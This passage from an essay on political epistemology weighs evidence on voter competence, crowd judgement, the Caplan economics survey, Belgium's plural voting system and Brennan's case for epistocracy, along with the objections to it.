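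The simple average was the closest thing in the tournament to an equal vote, and it lost to the analysts. The winning method gave some people more influence than others, as epistocrats recommend, but it based their weights largely on how accurate they had been on earlier questions of the same kind. Past accuracy is a much better guide than a university degree, which Belgium relied on when it gave educated citizens extra votes. Tetlock's first study also gives reason to doubt that credentials identify good forecasters. A country could get much of the benefit while keeping equal votes if it published forecasts before a referendum from a panel whose accuracy is scored. The panel could estimate how likely a surge is, but voters would still have to decide how much the interests of the three villages outside the barrier should count.

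### Ordinary people as fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues tested people closer to ordinary voters. They paid 1,128 Americans, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate the accuracy of news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Each person rated 20 articles, drawn at random from 207, after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half the participants also saw who had published each article. Three professional fact-checkers separately researched all 207, spending up to half an hour on each.

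The three professionals gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants knew the publisher, the average rating of a group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which was not significantly different from the correlation among the professionals. A group of 22 reached 0.66.

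This comparison somewhat overstates the crowd's performance. It compares the crowd with the average of three professionals' ratings, which is less noisy than any one professional's, but compares the professionals with one another individually. If the three ratings vary about equally, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to only about 0.57 with a single professional. The lay groups came close to the fact-checkers but probably didn't surpass them.

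Another test measured how well the ratings separated articles that most of the professionals had called true from the rest. Given one article of each kind, a group of 26 who knew the publishers rated the one called true higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% where the professionals had been unanimous, but between 74% and 78% where they had disagreed. Individual participants often misjudged articles even when their group did well.

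The results on political knowledge are directly relevant to whether uninformed people should have a say. People who knew more about politics agreed more with the fact-checkers. Yet groups of 26 drawn from the more knowledgeable half of the participants did not do significantly better than groups of the same size drawn from all of them. The less knowledgeable participants' errors seem to have been mostly random, so averaging cancelled them. Selecting more knowledgeable people did roughly halve the number needed to agree with the fact-checkers as much as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. This would save money for a company that pays for each rating, but a country with millions of voters doesn't need to reduce the number of people it consults.

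These groups should not be treated as a small electorate, for several reasons. About two thirds of the participants had a degree, and the sample did not represent the country. Allen and colleagues compared the groups' ratings with the opinions of three fact-checkers, so they could not detect errors that the fact-checkers shared with the public. Facebook supplied the articles, and the researchers could not inspect how it chose them. They also deliberately balanced the groups by party, which works best where two camps are of similar size. Where a majority shares a false belief about a minority, averaging everyone's ratings could result in the belief being rated as true.

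The researchers also decided who rated what. David Rand, a co-author of the study, told ZME Science that if users can choose what to rate, the only ones who do may be those who want to manipulate the result. His bigger worry was that nobody would bother, since everyone benefits from accurate ratings whether or not they contribute. Voters have a similar reason not to study the issues. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a later review by the same group (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023), concludes that crowds can help identify misinformation. This strengthens the case for well-designed panels of lay people, but it doesn't solve the problem of who takes part when participation is voluntary.

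### Crowds of AI models

Researchers have begun to run the same kind of experiment on AI models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before each round. The models first answered separately, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a winner and a probability. The agreed forecasts had better Brier scores than the average of the separate ones. In two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing scientific papers, groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, much as ten copies of one searcher gained nothing on Hong and Page's ring. Copies of a model presumably share most of its errors, so they can correct little in one another. Models from different companies may also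 share errors if they learned from much the same text.

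## Economists and the public: errors that numbers do not cancel

The less knowledgeable fact-checkers did little harm to their groups because their errors mostly cancelled. Defenders of democracy often hope that voters' errors cancel in the same way, an effect political scientists call the "miracle of aggregation". Even if only 2% of voters know which of two policies is better and the other 98% pick at random, the better policy wins with 51% as long as the guessers split evenly.

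The result depends on that even split. If a share *w* of the guessers choose the worse policy, the better one receives

0.02 + 0.98(1 − w)

of the vote, which is more than half only if *w* is below about 51.02%. If 52% of the guessers lean the wrong way, the better policy gets 49.04% and loses. Among a million voters, it loses by about 19,200 votes, while chance typically moves the margin by only about 1,000.

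When more voters know the answer, the better policy can win despite a stronger lean against it among the rest. If a share *k* of voters know the answer, the better policy wins as long as *w*, the share of the rest who choose the worse policy, is below 1/(2(1 − k)). This limit is 55.6% when a tenth of voters know the answer and 75% when a third do. The better policy can therefore win even when most voters are uninformed, but a slight lean can defeat it if very few know the answer.

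There are good reasons to expect voters' errors to lean in the same direction. Millions of voters may misunderstand the same fact or see the same campaign advertisement, as the political scientist Larry Bartels points out in *The Irrational Electorate*. Caplan (2007) makes the same objection in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters* and supports it with a survey that asked economists and the public the same questions.

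### The survey of 1996

In the summer of 1996, the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University interviewed 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists by telephone. The economists all had doctorates, worked full-time in the field and specialised in domestic economic policy. Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, analyses 37 of the questions. For 18 of them, the interviewer read out a possible reason why the economy was not doing better, and people called it a major reason (scored 2), a minor reason (1) or no reason at all (0). These are some of the average answers:

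| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| The federal deficit is too big | 1.73 | 1.13 |
| People are not saving enough | 1.39 | 1.50 |
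| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |

People who chose among the three answers at random would average 1. If the public consisted of random guessers and people who thought like economists, its average would lie between 1 and the economists' figure, as it does for saving and education. But on 11 of the 18 reasons, the economists averaged below 1 and the public above it, which random guessing can't explain.

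A question about petrol prices comes closest to a vote because it had only two answers. About 89% of the economists said "the normal law of supply and demand" was more responsible for a recent price rise, compared with about 27% of the public. Most of the rest blamed oil companies trying to increase their profits. If the economists were right, a referendum on this question would almost certainly have produced the wrong answer.

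Economists are richer than most people, and critics often accuse them of defending the rich or being conservative. Caplan therefore used a regression to estimate how far economists differ from people with the same income, education, job security, party, ideology, age, sex and race. Their answers still differed significantly on 31 of the 37 questions. Income explained almost none of the disagreement, since it had a significant effect on only four of these questions, and on three of them richer people agreed less with the economists.

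Ideology doesn't explain the gap either. On average, the economists were slightly to the left of the public. They worried less about high profits and executive pay than very conservative Republicans did, and less about immigration and welfare than very liberal Democrats did. In a second analysis, in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002), Caplan found that adjusting for ideology and party made the gap slightly larger, if anything.

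Education brought people closer to the economists, but how much closer varied greatly by question. With other characteristics set at the public's average, the regression predicts that 61.9% of the public and 40.3% of economists would call high taxes a major problem. Postgraduate education lowers the public's figure to 44.3%, which closes most of the gap. On petrol prices, it raises the public's support for the supply-and-demand explanation only from 22.6% to 30.6%, compared with 80.8% among economists.

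### Whether the economists were right

The survey shows that public opinion leaned one way on many questions. This counts as an error only if the economists were closer to the truth. That is easy to believe about foreign aid, which took up only about 1% of the federal budget and could hardly have been holding back the whole economy, but it is less obvious on other questions.

Economists can share errors, as the panel that misread the banks' figures in 2007 did. They study from similar textbooks, and people who already trust markets may be more likely to choose the subject. Adjusting for income and party doesn't correct for this, because the training itself distinguishes economists from everyone else. Economists also disagreed on some questions. Their answers on whether tax cuts were good for the economy varied widely, averaging 1.08 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 2 (good).

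Self-interest is harder to rule out than Caplan's result on income suggests. People with secure jobs and rising incomes agreed more with the economists, whose own jobs were secure and incomes rising. Security may help people see the economy as a whole, or make them careless about risks to others. A regression can control for how secure people feel, but a professor and a factory worker who feel equally secure may still have very different amounts to lose from imports.

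Some of the questions were also loaded. Asking why the economy was "not doing better than it is" invites people to find fault, and the public averaged above 1 on 17 of the 18 reasons. Some people probably agreed with whatever the interviewer read out. The petrol question makes people choose between explanations that can both be true, since oil companies can pursue higher profits because supply is short. Whether profits are "too high" is partly a matter of fairness. On Econlib, Caplan himself criticises a similar problem in another survey, which gave supporters of free trade two answers, with or without help for workers, but gave opponents only one.

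Wording cannot explain all of the gap. Another question asked, without suggesting an answer, whether trade agreements had created American jobs, cost jobs or made little difference. On a scale from 0 (cost jobs) to 2 (created jobs), the public averaged 0.64 and the economists 1.47. The survey's sample was somewhat more educated than the population, as voters also are, so the survey did not exaggerate voters' ignorance by interviewing unusually uneducated people.

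The survey is good evidence that public opinion about economics doesn't vary at random, and fairly good evidence that many people's opinions are wrong. It is much weaker evidence about what policy should be. Two people can agree that imports make a country richer and still disagree about whether to protect a town that would lose its main employer. The survey also dates from 1996, a fairly ordinary year for the American economy, and both economists and the public may have changed their minds since.

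### Why the errors lean one way

One common explanation for voters' lack of knowledge is *rational ignorance*. Learning about policy takes time, while a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so a sensible person may not bother. Suppose the storm barrier is worth $100 to each of twenty million people, one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the referendum, and an evening's reading makes a voter ten percentage points more likely to choose correctly. For that voter, the evening's expected benefit is

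$100 × 0.1 × 1/10,000,000,

or a ten-thousandth of a cent. But someone who cares equally about all twenty million people should count the benefit to all of them, which makes the evening worth $20. Rational ignorance is therefore a strong argument about selfish voters and a much weaker one about public-spirited voters.

It also explains ignorance better than error. People who know they haven't studied the causes of petrol prices should be unsure about them, and it isn't obvious why most would settle on the same wrong answer. Caplan's explanation is *rational irrationality*. He thinks people enjoy some beliefs, for example that foreigners are to blame for their troubles, and hold on to them more when being wrong harms them less. A shopkeeper who refuses to stock foreign goods loses customers. If he votes to ban foreign goods, his vote almost certainly changes nothing, so he can be careless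 about the truth without hurting himself.

This explanation fits the survey, but the survey can't confirm it, because it did not vary the consequences of a wrong answer. People could also err in the same direction without enjoying the belief. For example, when imports close a factory, the news reports the lost jobs, but the jobs that cheaper materials create elsewhere are hard to trace to any cause. Better information could correct an honest mistake about trade, but people who like their belief may avoid the information or explain it away.

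### Following parties and groups

Voters might choose well without knowing any economics if they follow somebody who does. A union member can ask what the union recommends, and a farmer can vote for the party that has helped farmers before. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, call this the strongest defence of voters in the research on their competence. On this view, surveys of knowledge are a poor test of competence, since someone can follow good advice without being able to explain it.

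However, some shortcuts are poor. In 1976, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale in Texas without removing the corn husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin suggested that Mexican-American voters had good reason to hold this against him, because familiarity with a group's culture is a test of whether a politician understands its problems. Bartels replies that nobody knows whether the test is reliable. Ford's rival, Ronald Reagan, may have known more about tamales while caring less about Mexican-Americans.

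Voters who follow a party also adopt its mistakes, just as voters who follow an opinion leader adopt the leader's mistakes in Condorcet's theorem. In a 1988 survey, a majority of strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, a majority of Republicans said the federal deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, though it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels notes that such mistakes are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general, perhaps because they pay closer attention to what their own side says.

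The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk tried to measure how well voters manage with the shortcuts they have. They counted a vote as correct if it went to the candidate who best matched the voter's own party loyalty, policy views and opinion of the candidates' performance. In the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, about 70% of votes were correct by this standard. That is much better than a coin toss between two candidates, but the standard is lenient, because the vote of a Democrat who opposed Reagan in the mistaken belief that inflation had risen could still count as correct.

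### Estimating informed opinion

A stricter test is what people would want if they knew more, which political scientists call their "enlightened preferences". Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* follows the political theorist Jane Mansbridge in defining these as what people would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the results of each choice. Nobody can observe these preferences, so researchers estimate them by comparing well-informed and poorly informed people from similar backgrounds.

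For example, suppose a town of 600 tenants and 400 homeowners is considering a property tax to pay for the storm barrier:

| Group | Number | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed tenants | 100 | 70% |
| Poorly informed tenants | 500 | 50% |
| Well-informed owners | 200 | 40% |
| Poorly informed owners | 200 | 45% |

In an ordinary vote, 490 people would support the tax and it would narrowly fail. If all tenants thought like the well-informed tenants, and all owners like the well-informed owners, support would rise to 580. Counting only the 300 well-informed people would give a tie, because most of them are owners. The method is therefore meant to add knowledge while keeping each group's share of the population, unlike giving the informed more votes.

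Real studies use many characteristics at once. For a vote between two candidates, Bartels's model was in essence

P = Φ[k(a₀ + Σaⱼxⱼ) + (1 − k)(b₀ + Σbⱼxⱼ)].

Here *P* is the probability that a person votes for a given candidate. The *x*'s are characteristics such as age, income, race and religion, and *k* runs from 0 for an uninformed person to 1 for a fully informed one. The *a*'s describe how these characteristics affect the votes of informed people, and the *b*'s do the same for uninformed people. The function Φ converts the sum into a probability. After fitting the model to a survey, the researcher sets everyone's *k* to 1, leaves the *x*'s unchanged and adds up the predicted votes.

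Bartels applied this to the same six presidential elections. A typical voter's probability of supporting a candidate was about ten percentage points away from the estimate for an otherwise similar but fully informed voter. The national results were off by an average of only three points. The miracle of aggregation seems to have worked in part, since most of the individual errors cancelled, but what remained could have swung a close election. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

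Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used the same approach on policy questions from American surveys of 1988 and 1992. Surveyed opinion often differed significantly from estimated informed opinion. On some issues the public looked more progressive than it would have if well informed, and on others more conservative.

An earlier article by Althaus, *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, shows how even random errors can distort a result. The miracle of aggregation assumes that informed voters know what is best for everyone, but they tend to be richer and may want different things from poorer people. Suppose 800 poorer people would favour a benefit by 70% to 30% if they understood it, but they don't, so they answer at random and split 400 to 400. Another 200 richer people understand the benefit and oppose it by 150 to 50. The poorer group's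 answers cancel out, so the richer group decides the result. The poll shows 550 people against and 450 in favour, though 610 would be in favour if everyone understood the benefit.

All these estimates have a serious weakness: they are not based on experiments. People who follow politics closely differ from their neighbours in curiosity, personality, values and the company they keep, and a regression on age, income and religion captures little of this. If informed tenants favour the property tax because people with egalitarian views are more likely to read about politics, teaching the other tenants about the barrier might not change their minds. Surveys also often test whether people know the names of politicians, which is not the same as understanding a policy. And since strong Democrats were wrong about inflation, the best-informed partisans may be a poor guide to what everyone else would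 think if they knew more.

Caplan's results on education have the same problem, since universities may change people's loyalties as well as their understanding. The estimates show that informed and uninformed people from similar backgrounds vote differently, and that the differences don't fully cancel, but not how anyone would vote after learning more. This limits their use as an argument for epistocracy, though the philosopher Jason Brennan has used evidence of voters' ignorance to argue for it.

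### Judging governments by results

Perhaps voters need no opinion about trade or taxes, and can just ask whether life has got better or worse under the present government and vote accordingly. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1981 that even uninformed citizens have this one solid piece of evidence. Governments that expect to be judged this way have a reason to govern well. But voters have to distinguish the effects of government from luck. To test whether they can, Bartels and Christopher Achen looked at events that no government controls.

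Their most famous case is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. Tourists fled, and some resorts were three-quarters empty at the height of the season. President Woodrow Wilson, a former governor of the state, stood for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels compared his vote in the four main beach counties with the rest of the state, allowing for his vote in 1912 and for the influence of local party machines. They estimated that the attacks had reduced his vote share by about three percentage points in those counties, and by nearly 13 points in the beach towns of one county. They concluded that when voters suffer, they blindly punish whoever is in office.

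Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, reanalysed the case and found the evidence very weak. Using all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012, they estimated that an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They then repeated the New Jersey analysis in 396 ways that a researcher might reasonably have chosen, for example by counting different counties as affected. The estimated loss was smaller than Achen and Bartels's in 91% of these versions and not statistically significant in 74%.

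The result for the towns depended heavily on one town, Sea Side Park. Achen and Bartels had left it out because they thought it had split in two between the elections. Fowler and Hall found that it had not, and including it cut the estimated loss to 5.6 points, which was no longer statistically significant. When they combined towns from all four beach counties, Wilson's vote changed by almost the same amount in beach towns as in towns slightly inland.

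Fowler and Hall also compared coastal counties with inland ones in 593 state elections where there had been no recent shark attacks. In 32% of them, the difference was at least as large as the one in New Jersey. People on the coast often have different jobs and politics from people inland, so their votes often move differently. A three-point gap is therefore weak evidence that shark attacks caused it.

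In their reply, *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) say they never expected shark attacks in general to affect elections. The 1916 attacks mattered, they argue, because they ruined local businesses and because people explicitly blamed Wilson. They also defend their choice of counties. For example, Fowler and Hall sometimes counted Hudson County as coastal, though its waterfront consisted of docks and warehouses and attracted few holidaymakers. They argue that Fowler and Hall, in correcting the town data, wrongly assumed that local elections worked then as they do now. With that mistake fixed, they say, the effect returns.

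Some of these points are fair, and choosing counties with no knowledge of their history is a poor way to test a historical claim. But the reply doesn't solve the problem with coastal counties. Achen and Bartels object that Fowler and Hall never say what else could have moved the beach vote in 1916, but such swings are common, and one of this size could easily have happened without sharks, even if nobody can identify the other cause. The 32% figure is only a rough guide, since the comparison could not reproduce every detail of the New Jersey analysis. Still, the shark attacks should probably not count for much in judging voters. The debate continues, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) has returned to the attacks and their effect on tourism.

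Achen and Bartels report that over the twentieth century, the president's party usually lost votes in states that had suffered droughts or unusually wet weather. Bartels also points to the Depression of the 1930s, when American voters replaced Republicans with Democrats and Australian voters replaced a Labor government with conservatives. The economy recovered in both countries, and both new ruling parties stayed in office for most of the next decade. Voters in both countries were probably rewarding whoever was in office when things improved, since the parties' programmes were so different that it is unlikely that both were the right cure.

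But voters who turn against a government after a disaster are not necessarily irrational. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that disasters give voters new information about their leaders. Suppose voters think there is a 60% chance that the government is competent and a 50% chance that the opposition is. In a quiet year, they keep the government. Now suppose a flood shows whether the government is competent by revealing whether it had prepared properly. Voters then keep it only if it had, so such governments lose office after 40% of floods, even though voters don't blame them for the flood itself. A government that voters thought only 40% likely to be competent would benefit from a flood, because it would have a chance to show that it was competent. This argument applies much better to floods than to shark attacks, which a president could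 do little to prepare for.

Even unreasonable voters can give governments useful incentives. If voters punish the government for every flood, whether or not it was at fault, ministers have a strong reason to build storm barriers. They may also spend too much on those barriers and too little on dangers that voters don't notice.

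## Belgium's plural vote: giving the educated more votes

If uninformed voters tend to make the same mistakes, one remedy is to give better-informed voters more influence. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed this in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted nearly every adult to vote, women included, because rulers easily overlook people without a vote and because taking part in politics educates people. But he didn't think everyone's vote should count equally. He argued that when two people with a shared interest disagree, the wiser one's opinion should carry more weight.

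Mill suggested using occupation as a rough sign of wisdom until there was a national system of examinations. He assumed that a foreman is usually more intelligent than a labourer, and a banker more intelligent than a shopkeeper. In a pamphlet of 1859 he had proposed one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. He thought wealth alone should earn no extra votes, since people often owe it to luck, and that anyone, however poor, should be able to earn them by passing an examination.

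He also held that the educated, and the class most of them came from, must never be able to outvote everyone else. Extra votes were meant to protect them from laws that served only the uneducated majority, without letting them pass laws that served only themselves. If a share *f* of voters gets extra votes, they must therefore average fewer than (1 − f)/f votes each. That limit is about 5.7 votes when 15% of voters get extra votes and about 1.9 when 35% do.

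Mill would still have denied many adults the vote: those who paid no taxes, those who received poor relief, and those who could not copy out a sentence and do a simple sum in front of the official who registered voters.

### Who got extra votes in Belgium

Until 1893, only men who paid enough direct tax, about 2% of the population, could vote in Belgium's national elections. In April 1893, the workers' movement called a general strike for universal male suffrage. Within a week, parliament accepted a compromise suggested by the Catholic deputy Albert Nyssens, under which every man could vote but some had two or three votes. The electorate grew to more than 21% of the population, according to the Belgian Senate's history of the reform, *Suffrage universel pur et simple* (Sénat, 2019).

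Bouhon (2021), in *L'avènement du suffrage universel masculin il y a un siècle*, sets out the conditions. For the lower house, every man aged 25 or over who had lived in the same municipality for a year had one vote. He got a second for his family if he was at least 35, was married or a widower with legitimate descendants, and paid at least five francs a year in tax on his home. He also got an extra vote if he owned real estate worth 2,000 francs, or received at least 100 francs a year from government bonds or a savings-bank annuity. Men with a higher-education diploma or a certificate of full secondary schooling got two extra votes, as did men whose posts or professions implied that much schooling, but nobody could have more than three votes in total.

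De Briey, Héraut and Ottaviani (2009), in *On Behalf of Children?*, estimate that about 20% of the 1.4 million voters had two votes and about 15% had three. That gives roughly these totals:

| Votes per man | Voters | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 910,000 | 910,000 |
| Two | 280,000 | 560,000 |
| Three | 210,000 | 630,000 |

The 35% of voters with more than one vote held about 57% of the votes. They averaged 2.4 votes each, well above Mill's limit of 1.9 if we count them as a single class. Not all of them were middle-class, since many miners and factory workers who owned homes had two or even three votes. But the Chambre des Représentants' *Proposition de loi tendant à la revision de divers articles* (1912), a bill to abolish the system, points out that almost all the men with only one vote were workers. For the Senate, where voters had to be at least 30, it gives figures of 752,881 men with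 one vote each and 687,260 with 1,575,834 votes between them.

### How little of it rewarded knowledge

Most of the extra votes in Belgium's system had nothing to do with education, although the system is often described as giving extra votes to the educated. The deputies counted just over 50,000 men who had three votes because of their schooling or profession. Even if all of these men could vote for the Senate, they had only about 100,000 of the 890,000 extra votes in Senate elections, or one in nine. Many would have had three votes anyway, as property owners and heads of families. The education rule mattered most to schoolteachers and to Catholic priests, who could not qualify for the family vote.

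Supporters of the other extra votes gave reasons connected with judgement. They took property as evidence that a man was independent and could manage his affairs, and they expected a father to be used to considering other people's interests. These are weak signs of competence, since someone can inherit a house, for example. Nyssens was more candid about property in 1893, when he said plural voting could be conservative only if it reserved a considerable share of influence for property owners. That is an argument about whose interests should prevail, and Mill had rejected it.

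The system had drifted far from rewarding education. Cities had more educated voters, but the countryside had more votes per man, because more villagers owned property and many city families rented rooms on which they paid no household tax. The socialist leader Émile Vandervelde published the figures in 1899 with the Chambre des Représentants' *Proposition de revision de l'article 47 de la Constitution*. In Molenbeek, a working-class suburb of Brussels, 12,694 voters held 16,794 votes, or 1.32 each, while in the nearby rural canton of Vilvoorde, 6,317 voters held 12,015, or 1.90 each.

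### Party strength and the end of the system

The Catholic party, which had governed alone since 1884, kept its majority after the reform. In 1894 it won 53% of the votes and 68% of the seats. The gap came from a different rule, which gave a party with more than half the votes in a district all of that district's seats. Belgium replaced this rule with proportional representation in 1899, and the Catholics' share of seats fell to 57% the next year.

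It's harder to say how much of the Catholic vote came from plural voting, because officials mixed all the ballots in the same boxes. Vandervelde argued that extra votes had decided close contests. In Nivelles, for example, the Catholics beat the socialists by 29,600 votes to 29,000 in 1896, in a district with nearly 25,000 extra votes. A 52% to 48% split of those extra votes in the Catholics' favour would have more than accounted for the difference, but nobody knows how they split. The deputies behind the 1912 bill quote a less partisan observer, the French law professor Joseph Barthélemy. He thought plural voting had very probably helped the Catholics, but only slightly, and that the socialists exaggerated its effect.

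The system also gave local officials many opportunities to cheat. During the Senate debate of 26 April 1893, recorded in the Sénat's *Annales parlementaires*, a senator named Robert predicted that investors would lend people government bonds so that the borrowers could claim an extra vote. Vandervelde later complained that local officials gave their friends votes they weren't entitled to, which was easier than inventing voters. His party had an interest in saying so, but in 1912 an association of municipal secretaries, with members from every party, reported that a correct electoral roll required about forty separate checks and unanimously asked for equal votes.

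Even some conservatives had doubted that the system could last. The Catholic politician Charles Woeste warned that workers would never agree to count for a third of a man. In April 1902, the civic guard shot six demonstrators dead in Leuven during protests for equal suffrage, and in April 1913 about 350,000 workers joined a general strike. The First World War made unequal votes impossible to defend. King Albert told parliament in November 1918 that equal suffering had created equal rights. A law of 9 May 1919 gave all men over 21 one vote each. The constitution still prescribed plural voting, and Bouhon explains that parliament knowingly broke it and amended it only in 1921.

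In the election of November 1919, the Catholics lost their absolute majority. This doesn't measure the effect of plural voting, since the war had also changed opinions and the voting age had fallen. Both Catholics and socialists expected women to vote Catholic, so Catholics who had long opposed votes for women now supported them, while socialists who favoured them in principle wanted to wait. The compromise of 1919 gave the vote to some widows and mothers of dead soldiers and to women whom the Germans had imprisoned for patriotic acts, but other women could not vote for parliament until 1949.

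### What ideal weights would look like

One senator in the 1893 debate, the industrialist Ernest Solvay, thought votes should ideally be proportional to competence, but he called the problem of measuring it insoluble. He supported universal suffrage instead, partly because he expected completely ignorant votes to cancel out like throws of dice. This argument is the "miracle of aggregation", and it fails if ignorant voters lean one way.

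If we could measure competence, and voters erred independently, the log-odds rule from Condorcet's theorem would give the ideal weights. A voter who is right 80% of the time would have a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the 60% voter had one vote, the 80% voter would get about 3.4. A voter who is right 70% of the time would get about 2.1, one who is right 90% of the time about 5.4, and one who is right 50% of the time none.

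Belgium's ratio of three votes to one would have been right if men with one vote were correct 60% of the time and men with three votes about 77% of the time, or if the figures were 51% and 53%. When everyone is close to chance, a tiny difference in competence justifies a large difference in votes, so a small error in measuring competence can make the weights badly wrong.

Diplomas measure competence poorly, because they show only that someone once studied a subject, while competence depends on the question. An engineer may judge the foundations of a storm barrier well but know little about which villages flood. Tetlock's forecasting research found that qualifications did little to predict which experts were accurate. In Belgium, earning a diploma also depended on whether a man's parents could afford to keep him at school.

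Even if graduates judge better on average, giving them a fixed number of extra votes can make the majority less accurate. Suppose 15% of voters are graduates who are right 62% of the time, and the rest are right 58% of the time. The majority is then most accurate if each graduate has about 1.5 votes, which improves on an equal vote about as much as adding 3% more voters would. Giving each graduate three votes makes the majority less accurate than an equal vote, as if 7% of the voters had stayed at home. The result then depends so heavily on a small group that its members' chance errors no longer cancel out as well.

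### Brennan's case for epistocracy

The American philosopher Jason Brennan revived the argument in *Against Democracy* (2016). He divides citizens into "hobbits", who know and care little about politics, "hooligans", who follow it like fans of a football team, and "vulcans", who weigh evidence calmly. He thinks most people are close to one of the first two types. He denies that voting has much value in itself, and argues that we should replace democracy if another system produces better and more just results.

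Brennan's main argument starts from juries. If jurors ignored the evidence, or didn't understand it, and convicted a defendant of murder, most of us would think the defendant had a right to a new trial, even if the verdict happened to be correct. An election can also deprive people of their money, freedom or lives, and they can't opt out of the result. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently, and that elections regularly violate it. His remedies include restricting the vote to people who pass a test, giving extra votes to those who pass, and letting a council of experts veto laws. He suggests trying such schemes on a small scale first.

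The jury analogy shows that equal votes don't excuse a careless decision, but it is less helpful for deciding who should vote. Courts choose jurors largely at random, then present evidence that the jurors must discuss, so a supporter of juries might prefer to inform voters rather than rank them. The jury argument also concerns the competence of the group, and people who individually know little may still decide well together, as they did in the fact-checking experiment. Brennan therefore has to rely on evidence, such as Caplan's, that the public's errors don't cancel out.

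Another problem is that hooligans, by his own classification, know a lot about politics, so many of them would pass a test of political knowledge. The partisans who were wrong about inflation and the deficit might have passed easily.

### Estlund's objections

Estlund's objection that being right doesn't make anyone boss applies to voters who pass a test as much as to the ten specialists. He also thinks no argument for giving them more power could satisfy all reasonable people, because people disagree about what political wisdom is. One person would want the test to measure knowledge of economics, and another moral sensitivity. Equal voting avoids this disagreement because it doesn't require the state to rank its citizens' judgement.

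Brennan replies that democracy makes somebody boss too, since a majority imposes its choice on people who voted against it. He claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. He also argues that if reasonable disagreement ruled out every test of competence, it would rule out a minimum voting age too. I think the main question is whether equal votes need the same kind of justification as unequal ones.

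A voting age treats everyone alike over a lifetime, because every child who grows up will reach it, whereas a test can permanently rank some adults below others. Estlund therefore has some reason to treat the two differently, though Brennan is right that an outvoted minority also deserves an explanation.

Estlund also objects that, even if education improves judgement, educated people may share biases that do more harm than their education does good, possibly including biases nobody has identified. The Belgian figures show how this could matter. Suppose parliament is considering a factory safety law that would benefit the country. Employers and professionals tend to underrate it, so only 45% of the men with extra votes support it, compared with 55% of the others. The law would get 51.5% support if every man had one vote, but only 49.3% with Belgium's weights, so it would fail.

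Brennan answers that the mere possibility of hidden bias counts against every electorate, including one with equal votes. He also cites evidence that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, and argues that poor people who don't know which policies would help them gain little from voting. His reply is fair when nobody can say what the bias is, but weaker when the privileged group has an obvious stake, as employers do in a safety law. And people who can't judge economic policy may still know that the police beat them or that officials demand bribes, and they need votes to remove the government responsible.

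### Literacy tests in the American South

Rulers can use a voting test to exclude a group, as white officials did to Black citizens in the American South. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to read any section of it, understand a section read aloud, or give a reasonable interpretation of one. White registrars chose the section and judged the answer, so they could give a white applicant an easy sentence and a Black applicant a long legal passage. Louisiana adopted a literacy and property test in 1898 but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote in 1867, when hardly any Black men could. The number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

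Poll taxes, whites-only primaries and violence also kept Black citizens from voting, so the tests don't explain the whole decline. But people who failed an unfair test could not vote out the officials who had written it. In Mississippi, about 7% of eligible Black citizens were registered in 1964. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests across much of the South and sent federal officials to register voters, and by 1967 Mississippi's figure was about 60%.

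Brennan replies that the people who wrote these tests wanted to exclude Black people, not to measure competence, and would have used another method if they had lacked this one. That is true, and a machine-marked test would at least remove the registrar's discretion. But an honestly marked test can also be unjust. In 1969, the Supreme Court stopped Gaston County in North Carolina from bringing back its literacy test, even if it applied the test impartially. The county had given Black children worse schools, so even an impartial test would have put them at a disadvantage when they tried to vote as adults.

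Somebody also has to write the questions, and every party has a reason to prefer questions its own supporters can answer. Brennan suggests letting a few hundred randomly chosen citizens decide what counts as competence. He thinks ordinary people know roughly what a competent voter is like, even if they aren't competent voters themselves, much as patients know what they want from a doctor. This is probably the best answer available, and it would be harder to rig than a test written by the government. The government would still have to leave the panel alone and keep the rules after losing an election, and the Belgian parties' arguments about women suggest how tempting it would be not to.

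### Computing an informed public's vote

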